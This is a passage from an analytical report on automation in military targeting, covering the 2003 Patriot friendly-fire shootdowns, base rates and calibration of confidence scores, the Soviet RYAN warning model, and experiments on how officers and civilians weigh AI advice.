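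Early guidance was not to use automatic mode at all, but that changed once the Army began using Patriot against ballistic missiles. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco write in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that in both wars against Iraq, batteries engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode".

Official sources disagree about how long the crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, gives less than 10 seconds. They may be counting from different moments, but neither explains its figure. A crew could radio a neighboring unit in a minute but could do little in ten seconds except accept or reject the system's label.

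### The Tornado, 23 March

Early on 23 March, local time, Tornado ZG710 was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The descent matched the Patriot computer's profile for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a Patriot battery, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen instantly.

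The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF's board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented the mistake anyway. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF mode before the engines started, and there is evidence that the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any IFF query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit might not display. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor, though a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

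The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The crew followed the rules of engagement, which allowed the battery to fire in self-defense. Once the computer had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, those rules largely determined whether the crew would fire.

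The crew could still have waited. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would have given the crew new evidence without their having to look for it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the missile had been real, they could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting.

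### The F-16, 24 March

In the next incident, on 24 March, an F-16 pilot about 30 miles south of Najaf fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked onto his aircraft (Associated Press, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, 2003). The missile damaged the radar, but nobody was hurt. CENTCOM announced the incident the following day.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the battery on automatic so that they could take cover, and that it misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody at the battery could correct the error, and the only person making a decision was the pilot. He also mistook a friendly force for an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the aircraft had fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air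 missile system".

The battery was reportedly in automatic mode. If it was set to fire automatically at hostile aircraft, it should have launched at the F-16, but it apparently didn't. The pilot's missile may have arrived first, or the automatic setting may have covered only ballistic missiles. Without a published investigation, the incident is weak evidence about how automation affects a crew's judgment.

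### The F/A-18C, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode. The system could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Switching a launcher to "ready" was therefore the decision to fire, although it sounded like a preparation.

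On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18C past Karbala, back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. According to CENTCOM's summary of its investigation, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the command center designated the track as one. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the fighting also reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

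This agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two Patriot batteries use the same kind of equipment and whatever causes an error in one may cause the same error in the other. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol speculated that two similar radars tracking one object in the same operating mode can generate a false missile track. If so, the second battery could have helped cause the error and then appeared to confirm it.

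Hawley also thinks there was a false track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. In his account, the tactical director at the command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor's own seeker to find, and it found White's aircraft instead.

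Official sources establish what the command center ordered, but not whether the battery was in automatic mode. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes CENTCOM's summary as stating that the command center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two interceptors launched, and that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. The quoted passages do not mention automatic mode. The main source for that detail is Hawley, who led the Army's study of the human errors but was giving his own views in 2017. His account is very likely right, because it fits CENTCOM's wording and the 2005 laboratory report confirms that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles automatically during the war. The Washington Post paraphrased the order as one to launch two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate, but the words that NBC News quotes are about launch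 status.

If Hawley is right, commanders had added an approval step to a system in veto mode, and the person who gave the approval did not realize they were giving it.

The accounts also differ on what the radars showed. CENTCOM concluded that the crews mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, whereas Hawley describes a track with no real object behind it. Better rules for telling aircraft from missiles might prevent the first error but would do less to prevent the second.

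The crew could still have aborted the missiles in flight. An Army board later found that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley called this hindsight bias. According to White's father, the missiles hit less than 10 seconds after the pilot saw them launch, so the director would have had to realize the mistake almost at once.

*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes the Army's eventual fix, a feature called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Like standby, it blocks automatic launches, but nobody can mistake consenting to an engagement for preparing for one.

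| Factor | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Computer labeled a descending aircraft an anti-radiation missile | Battery reportedly labeled the jet hostile; pilot took the battery for an enemy one | Two batteries reported a ballistic missile |
| IFF | Aircraft did not reply; battery lacked codes for a second mode | Not established | Not established |
| Communications | Battery had only a radio relay to headquarters | Not established | Reports reached the command center and reinforced each other |
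| Rules | Permitted self-defense against the supposed missile | Not established | Soldiers violated the procedure for launch status |
| Human decision | Crew fired without waiting for more evidence | Pilot fired; battery's crew had reportedly taken cover | Director ordered launchers to ready, apparently without intending to fire |

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team what had led the Army to these accidents. He worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". He also wanted to know how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

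American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Hawley reports that nine destroyed ballistic missiles and the other two were the fratricides, a rate of 18 percent. With so few engagements, one fewer accident would have lowered the rate to 10 percent. The risk to a pilot on any given flight was far lower, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down two aircraft.

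Hawley traced the accidents to "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automate whatever they can, and users then adopt the result, without considering how it affects the people involved. Operators must handle whatever the machine can't. Patriot's developers paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were, whether a person could do them, or how to train someone for them. They assumed that crews would catch the computer's classification errors, but nobody had tested whether crews could.

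The Army had several warnings before 2003. Early studies that Hawley worked on found automatic mode unsuitable for use against ordinary aircraft because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. After the 1991 Gulf War there were anecdotal reports of near misses. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defense, but his calls for caution had no effect. An officer who investigated the 2003 accidents later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and made simulated engagements of friendly forces in an April 2002 exercise. An Army briefing described by Government Executive said that too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and tests.

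But Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made these warnings easy to ignore, and it encouraged users to adopt a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practiced set routines and learned little about what to do when the computer was wrong. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. In Hawley's view, the crews of 2003 did what they had been trained to do, and most of the responsibility lay with developers, trainers and commanders who had made their decisions years earlier.

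He called the result automation bias. The term fairly describes the Army, which taught soldiers to trust Patriot completely although its own tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks. It fits the soldiers less well, because they had little reason to know the system's record. The crew that shot down the Tornado sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query before firing, and the lack of a reply was consistent with the label on their screen.

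Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". To supervise a computer, a crew must notice its errors, which requires knowing something about how it fails and having some independent idea of what is in the sky. A crew without this knowledge can only accept the computer's recommendations, so the battery fires at the same tracks as it would in automatic mode.

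Adding a consent button may therefore achieve very little, and the Tornado shootdown shows that training alone may not achieve much more. The RAF's board described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but their training covered generic threats rather than the specific threat from Iraq or how to recognize false alarms. Better training could have taught them to distrust a lone missile symbol and wait, but even experts in the same van would have lacked the IFF codes and the wider air picture needed to identify what was flying toward them.

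By 2017, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, because people are very bad at staying alert for rare failures. He reported that operational tests of new Patriot software were still producing incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as planned. If he is right about human vigilance, the Army cannot use training to fix a design that depends on operators staying alert.

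### The case for speed

Iraq was firing missiles at coalition troops. On 20 March, the first day of the war, an officer of the 101st Airborne Division reported two genuine attacks, both stopped by Patriot (Matise, 2003, *Missile attacks on U.S. troops in Kuwait foiled*). The Defense Science Board found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the ninth was a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Claims about Patriot deserve some suspicion, because the Army's early claims from 1991 mostly did not hold up under scrutiny, but the evidence for 2003 is much better.

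Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for people to control every step. Operators who insisted on doing so in a mass attack could be overwhelmed, so distrusting the system can also lead to deaths.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and no more ballistic missiles came. If the rule had applied from the first day, some of the nine missiles might have reached camps full of soldiers, though nobody can know how many people would have died.

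Still, the need for speed is a limited justification, because several remedies for the Tornado accident would not have slowed the crew down. Programmers could have narrowed the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, and the Army could have made sure that the battery had its communications equipment and IFF codes before it went on duty. These measures would have made the crew's first impression more accurate without requiring more time to reconsider it.

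A rule that allows automatic fire against ballistic missiles but requires approval for all other targets protects friendly aircraft only if the computer can reliably tell the two apart. If Hawley's account is right, White died under roughly that arrangement. The computer had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile, so the rule allowed automatic fire.

The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but objected that Iraq in 2003 saw only nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 friendly sorties. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control over major system actions. It also wanted the military to fix its encrypted IFF, which had performed very poorly, and to give Patriot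 crews, who could be "very much alone", a better shared picture of the airspace.

### How the inquiries divided the blame

Britain and the United States both published their conclusions about the Tornado on 14 May 2004. Both stated that the aircraft's IFF had failed and that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, but they drew different lessons.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports CENTCOM's conclusion that the transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. The crew had followed existing procedures when it fired, and investigators found no negligence. By this account, the main fault was in the British aircraft.

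The RAF's board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, the planning of the airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The defense minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause, and that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

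The British account explains the Tornado shootdown better than CENTCOM's. CENTCOM cleared the Patriot crew because it had followed the rules, which was fair to the crew, but the RAF's board also asked why following the rules had killed two allies. IFF equipment sometimes breaks, and a safe air defense system has to allow for that. The board also criticized the British side, and the head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed its work, recommended adding a cockpit warning to the Tornado for IFF failure and checking every aircraft's IFF by radio query after takeoff.

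The Americans were much harsher in private. Hawley quotes classified Army inquiries that criticized a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Their findings are close to the RAF's but put more blame on the Army's culture.

The Americans were less consistent about individual blame. In the F/A-18C case, CENTCOM's public summary mentioned violated procedures, and the Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the missiles. But in December 2004 CENTCOM announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. The director had a few seconds to stop the missiles, while the decision to leave batteries in automatic mode with their launchers on standby had been in force for days.

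## What does a confidence score tell a commander, and what does it leave out?

During the invasion of Iraq, friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that a missile symbol on a Patriot screen was weaker evidence than the crews had learned to assume. Adding a confidence score to the symbol may not solve this problem. A score of "99 percent" may describe how often the system was right in testing, but a commander needs to know how likely this particular contact is to be hostile. The two figures can differ widely even when the software works as designed.

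### The same alert in peace and under attack

An imaginary detector flags 99 percent of hostile contacts and 1 percent of harmless ones. The probability that a flagged contact is hostile also depends on the base rate, the share of all contacts that are hostile, so it need not be 99 percent. The table shows the results for 100,000 contacts in a quiet period, when 1 in 1,000 is hostile, and during an attack, when 1 in 10 is.

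| | Quiet period | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile contacts | 100 | 10,000 |
| Hostile contacts flagged | 99 | 9,900 |
| Harmless contacts flagged | 999 | 900 |
| Chance that a flagged contact is hostile | 9% | 92% |

In the quiet period there are so many harmless contacts that the 1 percent flagged by mistake outnumber the real threats ten to one. Bayes' rule gives the answer for any base rate *b*:

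P(hostile, given a flag) = 0.99*b* / (0.99*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*))

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A hostile contact is 99 times as likely to trigger a flag as a harmless one, so a flag multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by 99. Odds of 1 to 999 become 99 to 999, a probability of 9 percent, and odds of 1 to 9 become 99 to 9, a probability of 92 percent.

A crew that doubts most alerts in peacetime and believes most of them under attack may therefore be reasoning well both times. But their screens don't show the base rate. The Vincennes crew's recent experience had made airliners seem far rarer than they were. A surprise attack creates the opposite problem, because the base rate of real attacks jumps before the defenders know it.

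A second alert may help much less than it seems to. If another detector with the same error rates flags the contact, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, the quiet-period probability rises from 9 to 91 percent. If it repeats half of the first detector's false alarms, the probability rises only to 16 percent. If both run the same software on the same radar returns, it stays at 9 percent. The two Patriot batteries that reported a missile in April 2003 were probably much closer to this last case than their crews realized. Intelligence reports have the same weakness, because an intercept, an analyst's note and a marker on a map may all come from one informant. Software that counts each as separate evidence will raise its score even though the additional reports contain no new information.

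### Is the score calibrated?

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 1,000 contacts scored at 90 percent, about 900 should turn out to be hostile. If only 700 do, the system is overconfident. But calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 0.1 percent of contacts in the quiet period were hostile, software that gave every contact a 0.1 percent chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a commander tell which ones were.

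A score can also be calibrated in one place and badly wrong in another. Suppose engineers test the imaginary detector on a range where half the contacts are hostile. There, 99 percent of the contacts it flags are hostile, so the engineers can correctly program it to display "99 percent". In a peaceful strait, where far fewer contacts are hostile, it should display 9 percent.

Engineers can correct for a new base rate if they know it, but correcting for contacts that look different from those in the tests is harder. Probasco and colleagues point out that models that had accurately predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. An enemy can cause a similar failure on purpose, and CSET lists deception among the factors that skew military data. The displayed confidence may not fall when this happens, because the software computes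 it from the same patterns that have stopped working.

Checking calibration requires comparing many scores with what really happened. A navy can do this for air defense by flying test targets past a ship, but it can't do it for wars, which are few and unlike one another. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, apart from those based on physics, few models of tactics or operations have ever been adequately validated. Yet according to reports noted in *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), a consultancy and contractors working with US special forces have already tested software for predicting an adversary's attacks. If such a tool gives an 80 percent chance of an attack this week, whether the attack happens can't show if 80 percent was the right figure.

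Erskine and Miller also worry that leaders will mistake a language model's output for reasoned judgment, when the model only predicts the next symbol. This description understates what current models can do, but the worry is reasonable when applied to confidence scores. A model generates a figure such as "80 percent" the same way it generates the rest of its text, and only a record of outcomes can show whether the figure deserves trust.

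### How sure is sure enough to fire?

Even a correct probability does not settle whether to shoot. Let *F* be the cost of a false shot, meaning one at a harmless contact, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning a failure to fire at a hostile one. If the contact is hostile with probability *p*, firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, since the shot is a mistake only if the contact is harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The two are equal at the firing threshold:

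*p\** = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Above *p\**, firing is expected to do less harm than holding fire. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false shot, *p\** is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. If a false shot is nine times as bad as a miss, perhaps because it could start a nuclear war, *p\** is 90 percent, and a 67 percent launch warning, the figure in a simulation discussed later, would not justify a strike.

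A threshold of 10 percent means accepting that up to nine shots in ten will hit something harmless. The quiet-period alert, at 9 percent, falls just below it. But if 1 contact in 800 were hostile instead of 1 in 1,000, the same alert would mean an 11 percent chance that the contact was hostile, and the formula would favor shooting. No captain knows the base rate that precisely, so in a case this close the formula is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for deciding whether to fire.

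The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. A radio call or a second look is most useful near the threshold, where firing and holding fire have about the same expected harm and good information could prevent either mistake. Far from the threshold, new information is less likely to change the decision. Waiting is also risky, and in air defense the delay may lead to the loss of the ship.

The confidence score includes neither *F* nor *M*. To set them, someone has to make a moral judgment about how the deaths of foreign airline passengers compare with the deaths of the ship's own sailors, and a political judgment about how much risk of a wider war is acceptable. The law or the rules of engagement may also forbid a shot that the calculation supports.

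Designers make some of these judgments before the system reaches a crew. Suppose they set the imaginary detector more strictly, so that it flagged 90 percent of hostile contacts and only 0.1 percent of harmless ones. In the quiet period, the chance that an alert was a real threat would rise from 9 to 47 percent, but the detector would miss 10 of every 100 hostile contacts instead of 1. Choosing between these settings requires deciding how bad each kind of error is. A crew that sees only the flagged contacts cannot undo that choice, because it cannot review the rest. CSET recommends that commanders prepare their forces to adjust software settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change, which would at least let commanders make the choice. A fixed confidence level for a whole list of targets, of the kind commanders reportedly accepted in Gaza, is cruder, because the harm from a mistake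 differs from one target to the next.

### From "this is a launcher" to "striking it is wise"

Suppose software gives a well-calibrated 95 percent chance that a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher, and the commander wants to stop it from firing. Officers estimate that a real launcher there would have a 60 percent chance of being about to fire, and that a strike would have a 70 percent chance of destroying it in time. The strike then has about a 40 percent chance of preventing a launch (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7), but the software displays only the 95 percent.

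Better image recognition would hardly help, since raising the 95 percent to 100 would raise the 40 percent only to 42. Most of the uncertainty is about what the enemy intends and whether the strike would work. Even the 40 percent doesn't account for harm to people living nearby or for the enemy's response.

Software can also estimate some of these quantities much more reliably than others. Probasco and colleagues would put more trust in a prediction based on well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data, such as a forecast of where a ballistic missile will land. They compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. The comparison fits because an opponent who learns of the prediction has a reason to do something else. If a system shows "95 percent launcher" and "70 percent chance of no retaliation" in the same typeface, a commander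 could easily forget how much the evidence behind them differs.

### Do numbers make officials more willing to act?

Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. Defenders of such rules fear that a number makes a guess look scientific and so encourages leaders to act on it. But words can also be misread. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, 2018) recounts that a general involved in the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. He thought others had badly misread the word "fair" in the Joint Chiefs' assessment. Careful definitions can reduce the problem. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood sets of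 probability terms better when researchers had based them on evidence of how people interpret the words than when they came from American or British intelligence bodies.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the fear about numbers on 407 national security officials, most of them US officers around the rank of colonel, and on civilians recruited online. Participants read about proposed operations such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some saw estimates in words ("likely"), and others saw the equivalent percentages (65 percent). Participants then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

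Percentages did not make people more willing to act. At Air University, where 199 officials read only one version of the hostage rescue, percentages lowered average support from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised willingness to wait from 3.14 to 4.11. At the National War College, where 208 officials read three scenarios, support fell by 0.92 for that same version but by only 0.10 overall, and the overall drop could easily be chance. Among 1,458 civilians, support fell by 0.45 overall.

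The experiment is good evidence against the fear that percentages make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that they make officers cautious, because that result comes mainly from one scenario. Some participants may also have taken "likely" to mean more than 65 percent, in which case the numbers reduced support by conveying a lower probability. That probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because civilians' support for the rescue also fell in the version that used "even chance", which is hard to misread. The estimates came from fictional human analysts, and participants had no time limit. The experiment tested support for particular operations, so we can learn little from it about trust in a machine's identification or willingness to widen a war.

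People who produced estimates themselves did worse when they used numbers instead of words. Friedman and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that certain statements were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of words, especially if they were already poor judges. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied how 1,894 national security officials judged uncertainty and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

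Analysts can disagree even when they express their confidence in numbers. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60 percent, while other analysts said 40, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it a "55-45 situation". The difference mattered only if the threshold for launching the raid lay between 40 and 60 percent. With a threshold of 30 percent, for example, both estimates would have supported the raid.

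### The Soviet index of danger

In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a program to detect an American surprise nuclear attack in advance. The program was called RYAN, from the Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", and it used a computer model to try to calculate how close such an attack was. The fullest description of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The review qualifies many of its figures with "reportedly", and censors have blacked out many of its sources.

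According to the review, the model went into service in 1979 and combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data. These reportedly reflected the military, economic and political factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data current. The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. KGB experts considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and 70 a desirable margin, while 40 was the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo once a month.

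The index measured relative power, not the probability of an attack. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever became decisively superior. A few years of poor Soviet economic growth could therefore bring the index closer to the danger line even if American intentions had not changed. Using factors from the Second World War to judge a nuclear standoff was also an extreme case of applying a model outside the conditions it was based on.

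The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of war, including blood drives and activity at slaughterhouses. Officers in London did not believe that an attack was coming. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of them, Oleg Gordievsky, who was secretly working for Britain, recalled that nobody wanted to lose face by contradicting headquarters. So they sent Moscow what they had, including a newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise, which went as a top-priority cable. Headquarters praised a report on a local campaign for blood donors. The Advisory Board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders demanded reports and the reports made them more anxious. Moscow treated the reports as confirmation, even though officers had sent them only because Moscow had asked for them.

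In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. According to many accounts, the RYAN program was central to this scare and helped persuade Soviet leaders that the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

The evidence that the index had this effect is poor. The Advisory Board wrote that the index's influence on the Politburo was "not clear", and found no sign that the military had tied it to any operational plan. The dates don't fit well either. The board gives the figure of 45 for 1984, and the cable about the cruise missile exercise went out in March of that year, four months after Able Archer.

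Archives from the Soviet Union's former allies weaken the case further. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, concludes from them that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that the fundamental decisions about it had not yet been made. The KGB did not complete its list of 292 warning signs until 1986, and officials across the alliance distrusted using computers for this work. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, finds that RYAN did not begin operating until 1984 and may never have worked fully.

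*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), an East German record from the time, reports that the KGB had created a unit to run the RYAN program only that July and was still revising its warning signs. The visiting KGB general also cautioned against being deceived by the number of signs. He explained that about a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might not trigger every sign.

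These documents mostly describe the system of warning signs, which may have been separate from the model that compared Soviet and American power, so they don't rule out that leaders were reading a monthly index in 1983. But the claim that they were reading one is qualified with "reportedly" and relies on a redacted source, and nothing shows that the index changed a decision. The National Security Archive (2018) maintains that the war scare was real, citing Soviet statements, military reactions to NATO exercises and the priority the KGB gave to RYAN. Even if the scare was real, the computer may not have caused it, since Soviet leaders could have built RYAN because they were already afraid.

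In 1984, American analysts told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Advisory Board's most useful criticism was that the analysts should have set out several explanations for Soviet behavior, and estimated how likely each was and how much harm would follow from wrongly dismissing it. This applies the reasoning behind the firing threshold to a whole crisis. Even someone who thought Soviet fear improbable had good reason not to provoke it, because being wrong could have led to nuclear war. The American officers in charge during Able Archer saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond in kind. The board judged that they had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

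## Do soldiers trust machine advice about targets too much or too little?

A well-calibrated score is useful only if the person reading it gives it the right weight. For decades, psychologists have studied how people, often civilians and pilots, use automated advice. In 1996 Mosier and Skitka described people using automated aids as a shortcut instead of finding and weighing information themselves. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented the opposite habit, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake avoid it when they shouldn't.

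Accuracy can make people more likely to trust a machine too much. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people who check a hundred recommendations without finding a mistake learn to see checking as wasted effort. The accurate aid may still lead to fewer wrong decisions overall, but users who have stopped checking won't notice if the aid becomes less accurate.

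Researchers have only recently begun to test these habits on military tasks, and their results appear to conflict.

### Friend or enemy?

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested whether people accept advice about identifying aircraft. The 9,000 participants, adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

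People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it matched their first answer about half the time, which gave them no reason to change. If nearly all the changes came when the advice differed from the first answer, people changed their answers in almost half of those rounds.

Reliance on the AI varied with how much people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured this knowledge with an index of quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI applications. Their statistical model estimated that the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, 25 percent for people with some background, and 16 percent for those with the most. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their grasp of a subject. On this view, people who know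 nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more have learned its limits.

The curve is fairly shallow, though, and switching isn't always automation bias, because half of the advice was right and many people who switched were correcting a mistake. The average participant had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an aid that supposedly passed extensive tests. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

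The results for people who did badly during practice are better evidence that knowledge helps. Those with more background in AI were better at telling when to switch, with accuracy rising from about 50 percent at the bottom of the index to nearly 70 percent at the top.

### Cadets against civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds (20 of 516), and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592).

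Both rates are too low as measures of how people respond to bad advice, because the totals seem to include the rounds in which the AI was right. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the reported 516. Only about half of those can have contained wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues ran a regression on only the wrong-advice rounds, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI, the rates roughly doubled to 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

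Even these rates seem to include people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the AI's, so they had nothing to switch. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the timed rounds were about as accurate, cadets who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer about 11 percent of the time, and civilians about 35 percent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

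The paper also reports "algorithm aversion" in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the civilians', and concludes that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it was therefore apparently counted as rejecting correct advice. The appendix gives an example of such a round, in which a human analyst calls an aircraft friendly after the participant has already done so.

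The counts also support this. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds would have contained correct advice, and the paper classifies 229 rounds as aversion. That would mean cadets rejected 89 percent of the correct advice, although they could identify most of the aircraft correctly on their own. If they were right 77 percent of the time, they agreed with the AI in about 200 of those 229 rounds. The aversion figure is therefore weak evidence of distrust. The near tie between the groups also cannot support the paper's suggestion that cadets' training leaves them as reluctant as civilians to take good advice.

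The finding that cadets follow wrong advice less often is much better supported, but the cause of the difference is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI probably helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets did and before AI tools were so widespread. In the regression, a background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which fits poorly with the idea that such knowledge protects people.

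Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. They were also more skeptical than the civilians of the claim that AI is more accurate than people.

The experiment could detect only errors of commission, not errors of omission, because nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice.

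### When the evidence disappears

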